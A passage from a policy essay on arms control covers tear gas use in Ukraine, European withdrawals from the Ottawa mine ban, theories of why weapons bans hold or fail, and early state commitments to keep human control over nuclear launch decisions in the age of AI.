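The OPCW's designated laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from Ukrainian positions, but did not identify which army had used it (OPCW, 2024; OPCW, 2025). In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation of an attack on 20 September 2024. It was the first to connect such a weapon to Russian forces, according to Quell (2026), *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. Investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping a tear gas grenade. Ukraine also claims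 that a Russian state company mass-produces these grenades and that a military arsenal supplies them to the front (UNN, *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*).

Ukraine produced this report about its enemy in wartime, which is a reason for caution, but the OPCW assisted the investigators and confirmed that their procedures met its standards. The finding covers one grenade, and the total of 14,000 is still Ukraine's own count. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* reports that the United States and Britain have separately accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

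Tear gas rarely kills, so its military value depends on the weapons used with it. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW that Russian drones drop it to drive soldiers out of their shelters. According to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*, Western intelligence services reached the same conclusion and said that the Russians then fire on the exposed soldiers. American troops used CS tear gas against tunnels in Vietnam for much the same purpose. Cheap armed drones have made the method more useful, because they can deliver the gas precisely and kill whoever comes out.

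In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. That month Russia also failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. It received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Western countries have also imposed sanctions, but Russia was already under so many that a few more probably changed little.

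### The six tests for Washington and Moscow

The United States gave up less than the size of its stockpile suggests, because most of the weapons were old and already due for destruction. The binary shells are better evidence of what the army wanted. It fought for them for more than a decade and gave them up about three years after production began. Its main public argument was that the shells would force the other side to wear protective suits, and that argument became much weaker when the Soviet threat in Europe receded. Guided bombs, nuclear weapons and good protective gear all stayed legal.

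In the end, the United States fought harder to keep tear gas, a police weapon, than to keep nerve gas. An order that President Gerald Ford signed in 1975 allows American forces to use tear gas in war to save lives in certain defensive situations, such as rescuing a downed pilot or controlling rioting prisoners. The Senate made keeping that policy a condition of approving the convention. The United States still has a large defensive programme, which preserves some knowledge of the agents, and it could leave the convention on ninety days' notice, but it has shown no interest in bringing back lethal chemical weapons.

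The convention has required more of Moscow. Soviet chemists had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, and Western governments say that Russian agents used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 and another against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both. Poisoning individuals is weak evidence of what an army needs, but it suggests that Russia kept a capability it had promised to destroy. The grenades in Ukraine are stronger evidence of military demand, if the findings are right, because soldiers there seem to have used them routinely for years.

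No party, including Russia, has withdrawn from the convention so far, and there is no good evidence that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield. Ukrainian troops have masks, and Western governments have warned of serious consequences. The ban is under most strain over the mildest agents, which every police force can still buy and which drones have made more useful to armies than they were in 1993.

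## Landmines and cluster munitions: when a cheap ban became expensive

The war in Ukraine has made landmines and cluster munitions more useful. Most European governments had given up one or both under the Ottawa Convention of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, when few of them expected to fight a land war at home. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 changed that expectation.

### What the treaties ban

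The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which are designed to explode when a person touches them or comes near. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer them. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) adds that they must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and that no state may join with reservations.

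The ban depends on who sets off the weapon. A Claymore, a charge that throws steel fragments in one direction, is legal if a soldier fires it and illegal if the victim sets it off with a tripwire. Mines meant for vehicles are also legal, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that they remain so even with an anti-handling device, which can kill a person who tries to remove the mine.

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives, called bomblets, over a wide area. In many common types, 5 to 15 percent or more of the bomblets fail to explode and can kill whoever finds them later. The 2008 convention bans the weapon but exempts munitions that carry fewer than ten bomblets, provided each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Some governments negotiated the definition to keep weapons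 they already had. Australia, for example, kept artillery shells that each release two anti-tank bomblets. The convention also lets its parties fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions.

### Who joined

In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the two Koreas stayed out. South Korea relies on minefields along its border with the North, and India and Pakistan laid mines along their shared border during a military stand-off in 2001–2002. Canada, which had no such border to defend, destroyed its 92,551 mines the year it signed.

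Safe borders don't explain every state's decision to join. Angola and Cambodia joined because mines were killing their own people. Greece and Turkey, long-standing rivals, joined on the same day in 2003, so each got the other's commitment in return for its own. Ukraine ratified in 2005, when it did not expect a war with Russia.

Finland hesitated longest, putting off joining the mine ban until 2012 because its army had planned to use mines along the 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. Poland signed in 1997 but ratified only in December 2012.

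Governments near Russia were warier of the cluster munitions treaty. Of Russia's European neighbours, only Norway and Lithuania joined it, while Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Ukraine never did.

### What soldiers thought mines were worth

Armies use anti-personnel mines mainly to protect other obstacles. Engineers on foot can lift anti-tank mines by hand, and anti-personnel mines laid among them make that work slow and deadly. Anti-personnel mines also delay infantry where the defender has few troops. But attackers can clear a minefield that nobody is watching or firing on.

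In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940, written by a retired British brigadier, Patrick Blagden. It found no case in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome, and concluded that their limited usefulness did not justify the harm to civilians. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed it. That April, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. However, the Red Cross was campaigning for a ban, and retired officers no longer had to defend a front line.

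Serving American commanders disagreed. In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the regional commands told Congress that their troops still needed mines that destroy themselves after a set time. At the treaty talks in Oslo that September, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and an easier way to withdraw in wartime. The other governments refused, and Clinton did not sign.

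In 2002 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found no record that the roughly 118,000 mines American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War caused any enemy losses. But mines can also work by making an enemy take another route, which leaves little record.

In 1997, most European governments could believe they were giving up very little, and many had expert support for that belief. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many states may have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using. Poland had told the United Nations in 1995 that it stopped making anti-personnel mines in the mid-1980s, according to The Independent's *Poland ready to lay mines for ‘East Shield’ amid Russian threat*.

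### The exits

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the government gave notice on 6 September, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Ministers cited worsening regional security and the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine. Russia had fired them there since the start of the invasion, and the United States had supplied them to Kyiv since July 2023. Lithuania had never owned any, so leaving restored only the option of acquiring them. There is little public evidence that it has bought any since.

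In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced its own decision in April. *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), from the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, cites the country's "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment".

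| State | Notice given | Left Ottawa | Plans for anti-personnel mines by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No firm plan announced |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Plans production in cooperation with Finland |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million; contracts due by the end of 2027 |
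| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Up to 14.7 million; consulting manufacturers |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments left in peacetime, and the convention's withdrawal rule gave them a reason not to wait for a war. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends.

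President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered Ukraine's withdrawal in June 2025, but because the country was already at war, the wartime clause prevented it from taking effect until the fighting stopped. In July Ukraine announced instead that it would suspend the convention for the rest of the war. Its foreign ministry argued that the mass use of mines by Russia, which had never joined, created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), the convention does not allow suspension, and several parties sent objections to the United Nations.

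Ukraine had already accepted anti-personnel mines from the United States in November and December 2024. It has since made and used new ones, some 3D-printed or dropped from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Unlike the Soviet Union, which hid its breach of the germ weapons treaty, Ukraine announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the mine ban.

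### What the departing states are buying

Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the convention. It now plans to buy a million for about €100 million and to start production by 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. It could buy abroad, but many of its usual arms suppliers are in countries that still belong to the convention and cannot sell it mines.

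Poland wants far more. Portal Obronny's *Wojsko Polskie pozyska nowe miny przeciwpiechotne. Agencja Uzbrojenia rozpoczyna kluczowe konsultacje*, an article on a Polish defence news site, lists four types of mine, totalling 14.7 million, for delivery between 2026 and 2028. The final order could be much smaller, because the army's purchasing agency had only begun to consult manufacturers, and the head of Belma, the state-owned firm that makes Poland's mines, had expected demand for 5 to 6 million mines of all types. Five million of the planned mines are directional charges like the Claymore, which an operator usually fires by remote control. Poland could have bought those without leaving the convention, as long as it never fitted them with tripwires.

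Poland's largest signed mine contract is also for a legal weapon, anti-tank mines. In April 2026 it ordered 360,000 of them, including some for training, for 3.4 billion złoty (roughly €800 million), about eight times what Finland plans to spend on anti-personnel mines. Poland clearly values minefields, but the contract is weak evidence of how much it missed the banned anti-personnel mines.

Poland says it will store its anti-personnel mines and lay them only if Russia threatens to attack. Prime Minister Donald Tusk wants to be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours. Paweł Zalewski, a deputy defence minister, said the government did not want to close border land to its citizens in peacetime, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*.

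Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) does not list Estonia among the states that intend to make or acquire the mines. If Estonia buys none, it left the treaty only to regain the option.

### A ban only for states that did not need mines?

A sceptic can argue that the Ottawa Convention never constrained a state that needed mines. The great powers and the states with the most heavily armed borders never joined, and when the threat grew, the states most exposed to it left. In early 2022, eight parties had a land border with Russia, including its ally Belarus. Of the other seven, five have withdrawn and Ukraine has declared the convention suspended. That leaves only Norway, whose border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and in the far north, so mines may matter less there.

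On this view, it means little that 162 states remain, because most face no threat of invasion and many never had a large stockpile of mines. The small rise in membership elsewhere is not much better evidence. Lebanon is a partial exception because it joined during a conflict, but Israel had laid many of the mines on Lebanese soil, so Lebanon may have had more to gain from help with clearance than from mines of its own.

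The sceptic's argument is weaker if it identifies the states that needed mines only by looking at which ones left. Finland delayed joining for years because it wanted to keep its mines. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, both Finland and Ukraine raised the possibility of leaving the convention, but neither gave notice. Finland finished destroying its stock in 2015. Poland finished in April 2016, according to *Poland*, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official country record. The record shows only 16,957 mines left to destroy in 2013, but Poland had held about a million in the early 2000s and got rid of most of them before it ratified.

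Both governments therefore destroyed mines after the danger had visibly increased, and they stayed in the convention for more than three years after the full-scale invasion. This suggests that the treaty influenced their decisions. Finland's own factories will not produce new mines until at least 2028, six years after the invasion. If Russia had attacked in that period, the Finnish army would have fought without a weapon it once had in large numbers.

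It is hard to say how much this gap mattered. Finland kept directional charges that can also serve as mines, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026*, and it could still use anti-tank mines and artillery. Old mines also decay, so Finland would have had to replace some of its stock anyway. At €100 million, rebuilding costs less than 2 percent of a year's defence budget. The greater sacrifice was the risk of being attacked before the new mines were ready, which has not so far led to a loss.

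The treaty's member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines, with 94 states contributing to that total. They would probably have scrapped some of these without a treaty, but a state that wants mines again now has to find a manufacturer and wait. The treaty therefore made it harder to reverse course, even for governments that later left, and a ban on a weapon nobody had built could not have had this effect.

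### What changed after 2022

The sixth test is what a state does when a banned weapon becomes more valuable. In Antarctica and on the seabed, the value never rose enough to give a clear answer. Here the governments concerned believed the value had risen, and six of the seven most exposed parties stopped accepting the ban. In the cost formula, both p (the chance of needing the weapon) and V (its worth if needed) went up.

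How much V rose is less certain than the exits suggest. Russian minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, but they also contained many anti-tank mines, and Russian drones, helicopters and artillery attacked the troops trying to clear them. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, argued that Ukraine had delayed the invaders in 2022 by using almost three million anti-personnel mines on its border, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. Her claim would be strong evidence, but no independent source supports it, and in June 2022 Human Rights Watch reported no credible information that Ukrainian government forces had used such mines.

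The rise in p is easier to see, because Poland and Finland now think a Russian attack is possible and want every legal means of defence before one starts. Their departure is therefore good evidence that the ban had come to deprive them of a valuable option, but weaker evidence that anti-personnel mines are indispensable.

States outside the convention have also loosened their own restraints. The United States promised in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, but the Trump administration reversed the most recent American limits in 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, found images suggesting that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines from the Gator system in Iran in March 2026.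 Gator normally mixes anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, the combination that the United States tried to exempt from the ban in 1997.

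## What the cases have in common and what the bans achieved

The table scores each renunciation on the six tests for whether a state gave up something it wanted. "Low" means little sign of a sacrifice, "high" means a clear sign, and "some" means the evidence is mixed or disputed. "Unknown" means the state's records are closed or don't address the question, and "untested" means the weapon has not become much more useful since the state gave it up. The scores are rough judgements. The last two rows cover treaties on weapons that states clearly wanted.

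| Renunciation | Programme | Private views | Lack of a legal substitute | Refusals in the talks | Hedge, cheating or exit | When value rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic bases, 1959 (US) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Untested |
| Bombs in orbit, 1967 (US) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Bombs in orbit, 1967 (USSR, Russia) | High | Unknown | Low | Unknown | Some | Some |
| Germ weapons, 1969 (US) | Some | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
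| Toxins, 1970 (US) | Some | Some | Some | Some | Low | Low |
| Germ weapons, 1972 (USSR) | High | Unknown | Low | Unknown | High | High |
| Seabed missiles, 1971 (US) | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Poison gas, 1993 (US) | Some | Some | Low | Low | Low | Untested |
| Poison gas, 1993 (Russia) | High | Unknown | Low | Unknown | Some | Some |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 (Finland, Poland) | Some | Some | Some | Some | High | High |
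| Capital ships, 1922 (Japan) | High | High | Some | High | High | Some |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 (USSR, Russia) | High | Some | Some | Unknown | High | High |

By every test that applies, the United States gave up little when it accepted the bans on Antarctic bases, bombs in orbit and seabed missiles. The Joint Chiefs objected to two of these bans because the weapons might become useful later, but they could not name a current need for either. The United States gave up almost as little under the ban on germ weapons, where the main difference was that it had a working factory to close.

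Two of the bans were easy to accept only in part. Nixon gave up toxins against the advice of the Joint Chiefs and his defense secretary, though they had a use in mind for only one toxin. The Soviet Union had a real orbital weapons programme, but the wording of the Outer Space Treaty let it continue. A ban on every weapon that reaches orbital speed would have forced Moscow to give up a missile. The mine ban was a fairly light burden for Finland and Poland when they joined but became a heavy one after 2022, as the 1987 missile treaty had for Russia.

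Soviet and American germ weapons are both rated low in the column on substitutes, yet only the United States ended its program. Having a legal substitute helps explain why a government is willing to sign a ban, but does little to predict whether it will comply.

### Features the cheap bans share

Missiles on land and in submarines could reach any target that a bomb in orbit or on the seabed could reach, and nuclear weapons could serve the same purposes as biological ones. Negotiators also tended to exempt the variants that some government wanted. The orbital ban does not cover spy satellites, the Seabed Treaty does not cover submarines or underwater microphones, and the Antarctic Treaty lets navies supply research stations. Treaties on more useful weapons make similar exceptions, such as the mine ban's exception for command-fired Claymores. Because governments have to negotiate for these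 exceptions, they are often a better guide to what a government valued than its speeches.

Many of the weapons also endangered their owners. A satellite could drop its warhead on friendly ground, germs could spread to allies, and the wind could blow gas back. Antarctica doesn't fit this pattern well, since a base there was only remote and expensive. Such dangers can lead a state to give up a weapon without any treaty. Scharre and Lamberth describe a German bayonet of the First World War with a serrated edge for sawing wood. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with it.

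Finally, only the superpowers could have put a bomb in orbit or a missile on the seabed in the 1960s, whereas dozens of states can make germ weapons, poison gas or mines. This difference matches the record of compliance more closely than the others do. Nobody is known to have broken the bans on weapons that few states could build, while states have broken or left the bans on germ weapons, poison gas and mines. A weapon that many states can afford also tends to attract poorer ones, which have fewer substitutes. But a treaty with few parties can still fail, as the 1987 missile treaty did with only two.

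### Forty-four attempts

Scharre and Lamberth's survey lists 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. It builds on the work of the legal scholars Watts and Crootof. Watts thinks weapons are harder to regulate when they are effective, widely deployed and cause wounds that field hospitals can treat, and easier to regulate when they are notorious. He also considers how new a weapon is and how far it upsets the social or military order. Powerful states often try to suppress disruptive weapons, but he thinks they rarely succeed.

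Crootof considers only bans and lists eight factors. A ban is more likely to work if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot spare civilians, has little proven use and is not the only way to achieve some end. It also helps if the ban is narrow and clear, builds on an earlier rule and has public support, and if enough states join it, including those that own the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth reduce these lists to two questions. The first is whether states want the limit, given the weapon's military value and its horror. States have banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so useful. The second is whether the limit can work in practice, which depends on whether the line is clear, whether armies can obey it in war, whether states can see what others do, and how many states must agree. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted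 their targets collapsed in wartime. Legal form seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings.

The survey records how each attempt turned out but does not rate the weapons' military value, so the tally below adds a rating. Value is high if leading armed forces of the time relied on the weapon, low if nobody had built it or a legal alternative did nearly the same job, and disputed if soldiers or governments disagreed about its value. The outcomes come from the survey, grouped into three columns. The tally leaves out three ancient rules because nobody knows whether they worked.

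| Military value | Examples | Lasted | Partial or temporary | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Orbit, seabed, blinding lasers, poisoned bullets | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Disputed | Gas, germs, mines, neutron bombs | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| High | Submarines, bombers, battleships, nuclear arms | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Some of the survey's verdicts look generous or outdated. It counts superpower restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons as successes, although the United States built neutron warheads in the 1980s and both countries tested weapons against satellites. Since 2022, five states have left the mine ban, and the last US–Russian treaty on strategic arms has expired. Moving these four entries to the middle column leaves six lasting successes out of 14 in the disputed row and three out of 14 in the high row. Different ratings would change these figures, but the disputed row would probably still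 have the higher success rate.

Scharre and Lamberth call it an oversimplification to say that bans cannot work on any weapon with military value. More than half of the lasting successes in their survey concern weapons of disputed or high value, which partly supports them. But none of the four that concern high-value weapons got rivals to permanently give up a weapon they all relied on. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms only among their own subjects, and the agreements on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation and strategic arms left the great powers with their arsenals. The 1987 missile treaty came closest to doing so, but it lasted about three decades. So partial limits on valuable weapons can work, but complete bans between rivals almost never do.

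The low row has a weakness too. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful when it restrains what states do, and they list the Antarctic, space and seabed treaties among the successes. Downs and colleagues would argue that those treaties restrained almost nothing, so most of this row is weak evidence that bans work.

### Secrets as a rival explanation

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the rarity of arms control to the military risks of inspection. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on its armed forces in 2016. In principle, rivals could agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons and share the savings. Fear of secret cheating only partly explains why they rarely do, because a state could let inspectors look everywhere. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.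 No agreement is possible when the access a rival needs for reassurance would also give it a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. In each round the first state can spend k on a weapon, with a probability λ of success. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. Write S for what the two sides together save by having a deal and G for how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than after being caught. As in the tariff model, δ is the discount factor. A deal without inspectors is possible only when

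δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most the rival can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that it finds out, either because the weapon appears or because it detects a failed attempt.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, an attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds one time in twenty, and the deal saves 1 in total. If the weapon is worth 6 to its owner, the rival must have at least a 15 percent chance of detecting each failed attempt. If it is worth 9, the chance must be at least about 31 percent. If the rival's own spies and satellites can't achieve that, the first state has to admit inspectors, who raise τ. But this openness may tempt the rival to attack or to build up its own forces, so there is a limit to how much the first state can safely show. If detection requires more openness than that, the talks fail.

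Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, a deal is possible however great the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could make detection almost certain. Downs and colleagues concluded the opposite about trade, finding that deep enough tariff cuts always make cheating worthwhile. The results differ because in the trade model a cheat profits for a whole round before the punishment starts, whereas Coe and Vaynman make each round so short that a state caught at once gains very little. That assumption of short rounds suits warships, which take years to build, better than weapons that a factory could make in weeks.

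An unwanted weapon falls outside this model. The Coe and Vaynman appendix assumes that an attempt costs less than its expected benefit, so the state would arm without a deal. The article dismisses the opposite case as uninteresting. If the weapon in the example were worth only 0.5, an attempt would bring an expected gain of about 0.02 for a cost of 0.1, and the state would not make one. It would need no monitoring, but S would also be zero because there would be no spending for a treaty to save.

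Both explanations therefore predict that states would easily agree to ban bombs in orbit and missiles on the seabed. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases of weapons that states wanted and that were easy to monitor, and of weapons that states did not want and that were hard to monitor.

Battleships are the best example of a wanted weapon that is easy to watch. The naval powers all wanted more of them but agreed to limits without inspectors, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Talks on land and air forces failed. States could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft factories to military use, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because inspections would have revealed how weak its army had become, which ministers privately called the "bareness of the cupboard". Military value alone can't explain why navies accepted limits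 when armies didn't.

The superpowers' later talks also fit this pattern. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, and a similar one succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made launchers easy to count. The 1987 treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered moved around on trucks. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. Under the final plan, inspectors monitored one production plant, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. But Moscow's politics changed in the same years, and Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* attributes the largest agreements to the easing of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and thought his generals exaggerated the need for secrecy, so it is hard to say whether better relations or easier verification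 mattered more.

Bans on unwanted weapons that are hard to monitor support the other explanation. The United States accepted the orbital, seabed and germ weapons bans even though its officials doubted that anyone could fully verify compliance. Coe and Vaynman would expect no agreement on germ weapons, because the Soviet Union wanted them and could hide them. They are right that a ban does not hold under those conditions, but the treaty exists because the United States had no use for germ weapons and could tolerate some Soviet cheating.

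Iraq supports both explanations. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, yet it obstructed inspections until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. But Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so even inspectors who kept its secrets might have secured only a temporary deal. Secrecy had little to do with which states stayed out of the mine ban or left it.

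Military value therefore seems to decide whether a state will sign, and the trade-off decides which of the weapons that rivals want they can still limit and how they will check compliance. According to an article in War on the Rocks that applies this research to AI, verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. Egel and Vaynman (2021) add in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that a shared interest is often not enough either. They note that both sides' judgements about secrecy can change, as Soviet leaders' did in the 1980s.

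Neither explanation accounts for why governments write a treaty about a weapon that nobody wants, when they could just not build it. Vaynman, who counts about 225 arms agreements since 1713, offers a reason in *Enemies in Agreement*. States that trust each other's incentives can hold back without a written agreement. When political change in one country makes its future policy uncertain, the other may *hedge* by formalizing the understanding in an agreement with light monitoring. If the states expect each other to cheat, the same uncertainty can make them willing to risk a deal, but only with strict inspection.

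The bans on weapons that states had little interest in look like hedges against uncertainty about who would govern, because they are formal and mostly include little monitoring. Their timing fits this explanation less well. The Soviet Union had no change of leader shortly before the ban on orbital bombs in October 1963, and the pressure for an Antarctic treaty came from the arrival of Soviet scientists. Fear of what the weapons might become probably mattered as much as that uncertainty.

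### What a free ban is worth

The strongest benefit claimed for these treaties is that they stop arms races driven by fear of the other side's weapons. In the Coe and Vaynman model, each side knows what the other would gain from arming, so a race over a useless weapon never starts. Real governments have to guess, and their guesses about each other explain some of the American interest in orbital bombs and some of the Soviet Union's continued work on biological weapons. A treaty can reduce that fear even when the weapon is worthless, although nobody can show that the orbital ban did so.

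States can also agree on a ban before any of them has an interest in breaking it. William Foster argued for the seabed ban on the grounds that this can be easier than giving up a weapon already in service, and Scharre and Lamberth agree. Egel and Vaynman think that agreements among many states can lock in favourable conditions while states give up little by complying, and cite the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

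But early drafters have to guess what form a weapon will take, and they often guess wrong. The Hague ban of 1899 covered only gas in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters in 1915. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit did not cover a Soviet missile designed to come down before completing a full orbit. A ban based on a weapon's purpose may stay effective longer than one based on a technical detail. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers those meant to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use *dazzlers*, which blind a person only for a moment.

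The evidence that easy treaties led to harder ones through habit and precedent is mixed. Drafters clearly borrowed from earlier treaties, as in the space and seabed talks, and Scharre and Lamberth think that the mine ban probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. It is harder to show that earlier treaties influenced governments. The space and seabed treaties preceded the missile limits of 1972, but so did the satellites that made those limits possible. *Arms Control After New START* holds that changed politics, rather than arms control itself, altered the rivalry. If so, a long run of easy treaties would not by itself have led to the hard ones.

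The simplest objection to such a ban is that it reassures people about a danger that still exists. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, concludes that the American arms control process tends to produce agreements that fall short of their promise and leave the United States worse off, unless officials appoint a team to challenge the usual assumptions. Among bans on weapons that states did not want, the germ weapons treaty is the best example for critics like Dodge, although how much harm it did depends on how far the United States relaxed.

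The lack of inspectors is a related worry. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues call agreements without oversight fragile. A ban on an unwanted weapon is less fragile without oversight, because nobody has reason to build the weapon in secret. The 1987 missile treaty had some of the strictest inspections ever agreed, but it collapsed because Russia wanted the missiles. Oversight matters most if the weapon becomes more valuable, but by then the party that wants it can block new inspections.

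A rule can also survive a violation. Egel and Vaynman observe that Syria's use of gas did not lead other states to abandon the chemical weapons treaty in large numbers. Albertson (2026) is less confident and warns that the agreements on chemical and biological weapons will be the next to disappear unless supporters of arms control change course quickly. Which view proves right depends on how much more useful the weapons become, which no treaty controls.

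Governments can also win undeserved credit for banning weapons they did not want. American officials hoped that the Seabed Treaty would ease pressure for a complete ban on nuclear tests, which the General Assembly did not adopt until 1996. There is no evidence that the Seabed Treaty caused the delay, and each superpower had other reasons to keep testing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that supporters of one agreement may expect their benefits at different times. A president may want applause this year, while an arms control official wants a barrier that will matter in thirty years. A ban on an unwanted weapon can satisfy both, so letting the president take the applause may be necessary to get the barrier.

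The value of that barrier, like what states give up under the ban before counting any benefits, depends on whether any state comes to want the weapon. If none ever does, states give up nothing and the ban may achieve little beyond reassurance. If one does, its rivals gain roughly as much from the ban as that state loses. The orbital ban will be an example if American officials are right about Russia's anti-satellite weapon, because the United States would then benefit most from a promise that required it to give up almost nothing.

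## AI restraints that states have accepted and refused

By late 2026 governments had made several promises about AI, and the six tests for whether a state gave up something it wanted can be applied to them. The evidence is thinner than for the Cold War cases. Historians can read what General Wheeler told Nixon about germ weapons, but people outside government cannot yet read what today's commanders say about AI in private, so they have to rely on budgets, public statements and negotiating positions.

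### Human control over nuclear launch

In June 2022 Britain promised, in a policy paper on military AI, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. The next month the United States, Britain and France told the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that they would keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated this in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. These are policy statements, which a later government could drop without breaking any law. In December 2024 the US Congress went a little further by declaring in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

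China was slower to commit. In September 2024, about sixty states endorsed a document on military AI in Seoul that contained the same nuclear promise, but China did not. Two months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written as the two countries prepared for new talks in 2026, called this their only concrete understanding on AI so far.

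The Lima wording is narrower than that of 2022 because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to it. A country may still use AI to detect launches, track submarines, choose targets and draft attack plans, as long as a person gives the order. The 2022 promise also allows AI in all these tasks if people stay involved. General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, argued in October 2024 that AI should help commanders decide faster but must never make the decision.

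There is no good public evidence that any government planned to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the idea had supporters. In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that missiles were becoming too fast for human deliberation and that the United States might need an automatic response. A few weeks later Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and promoted AI for almost every other military use, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back.

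He could do so safely because the United States has other ways to make sure it can retaliate. A surprise attack cannot destroy submarines that the attacker can't find. A president can also authorise officers in advance to fire if Washington is destroyed, as Eisenhower did in the 1950s. Having people in the chain of command also protects their own side. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

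### The Soviet "dead hand"

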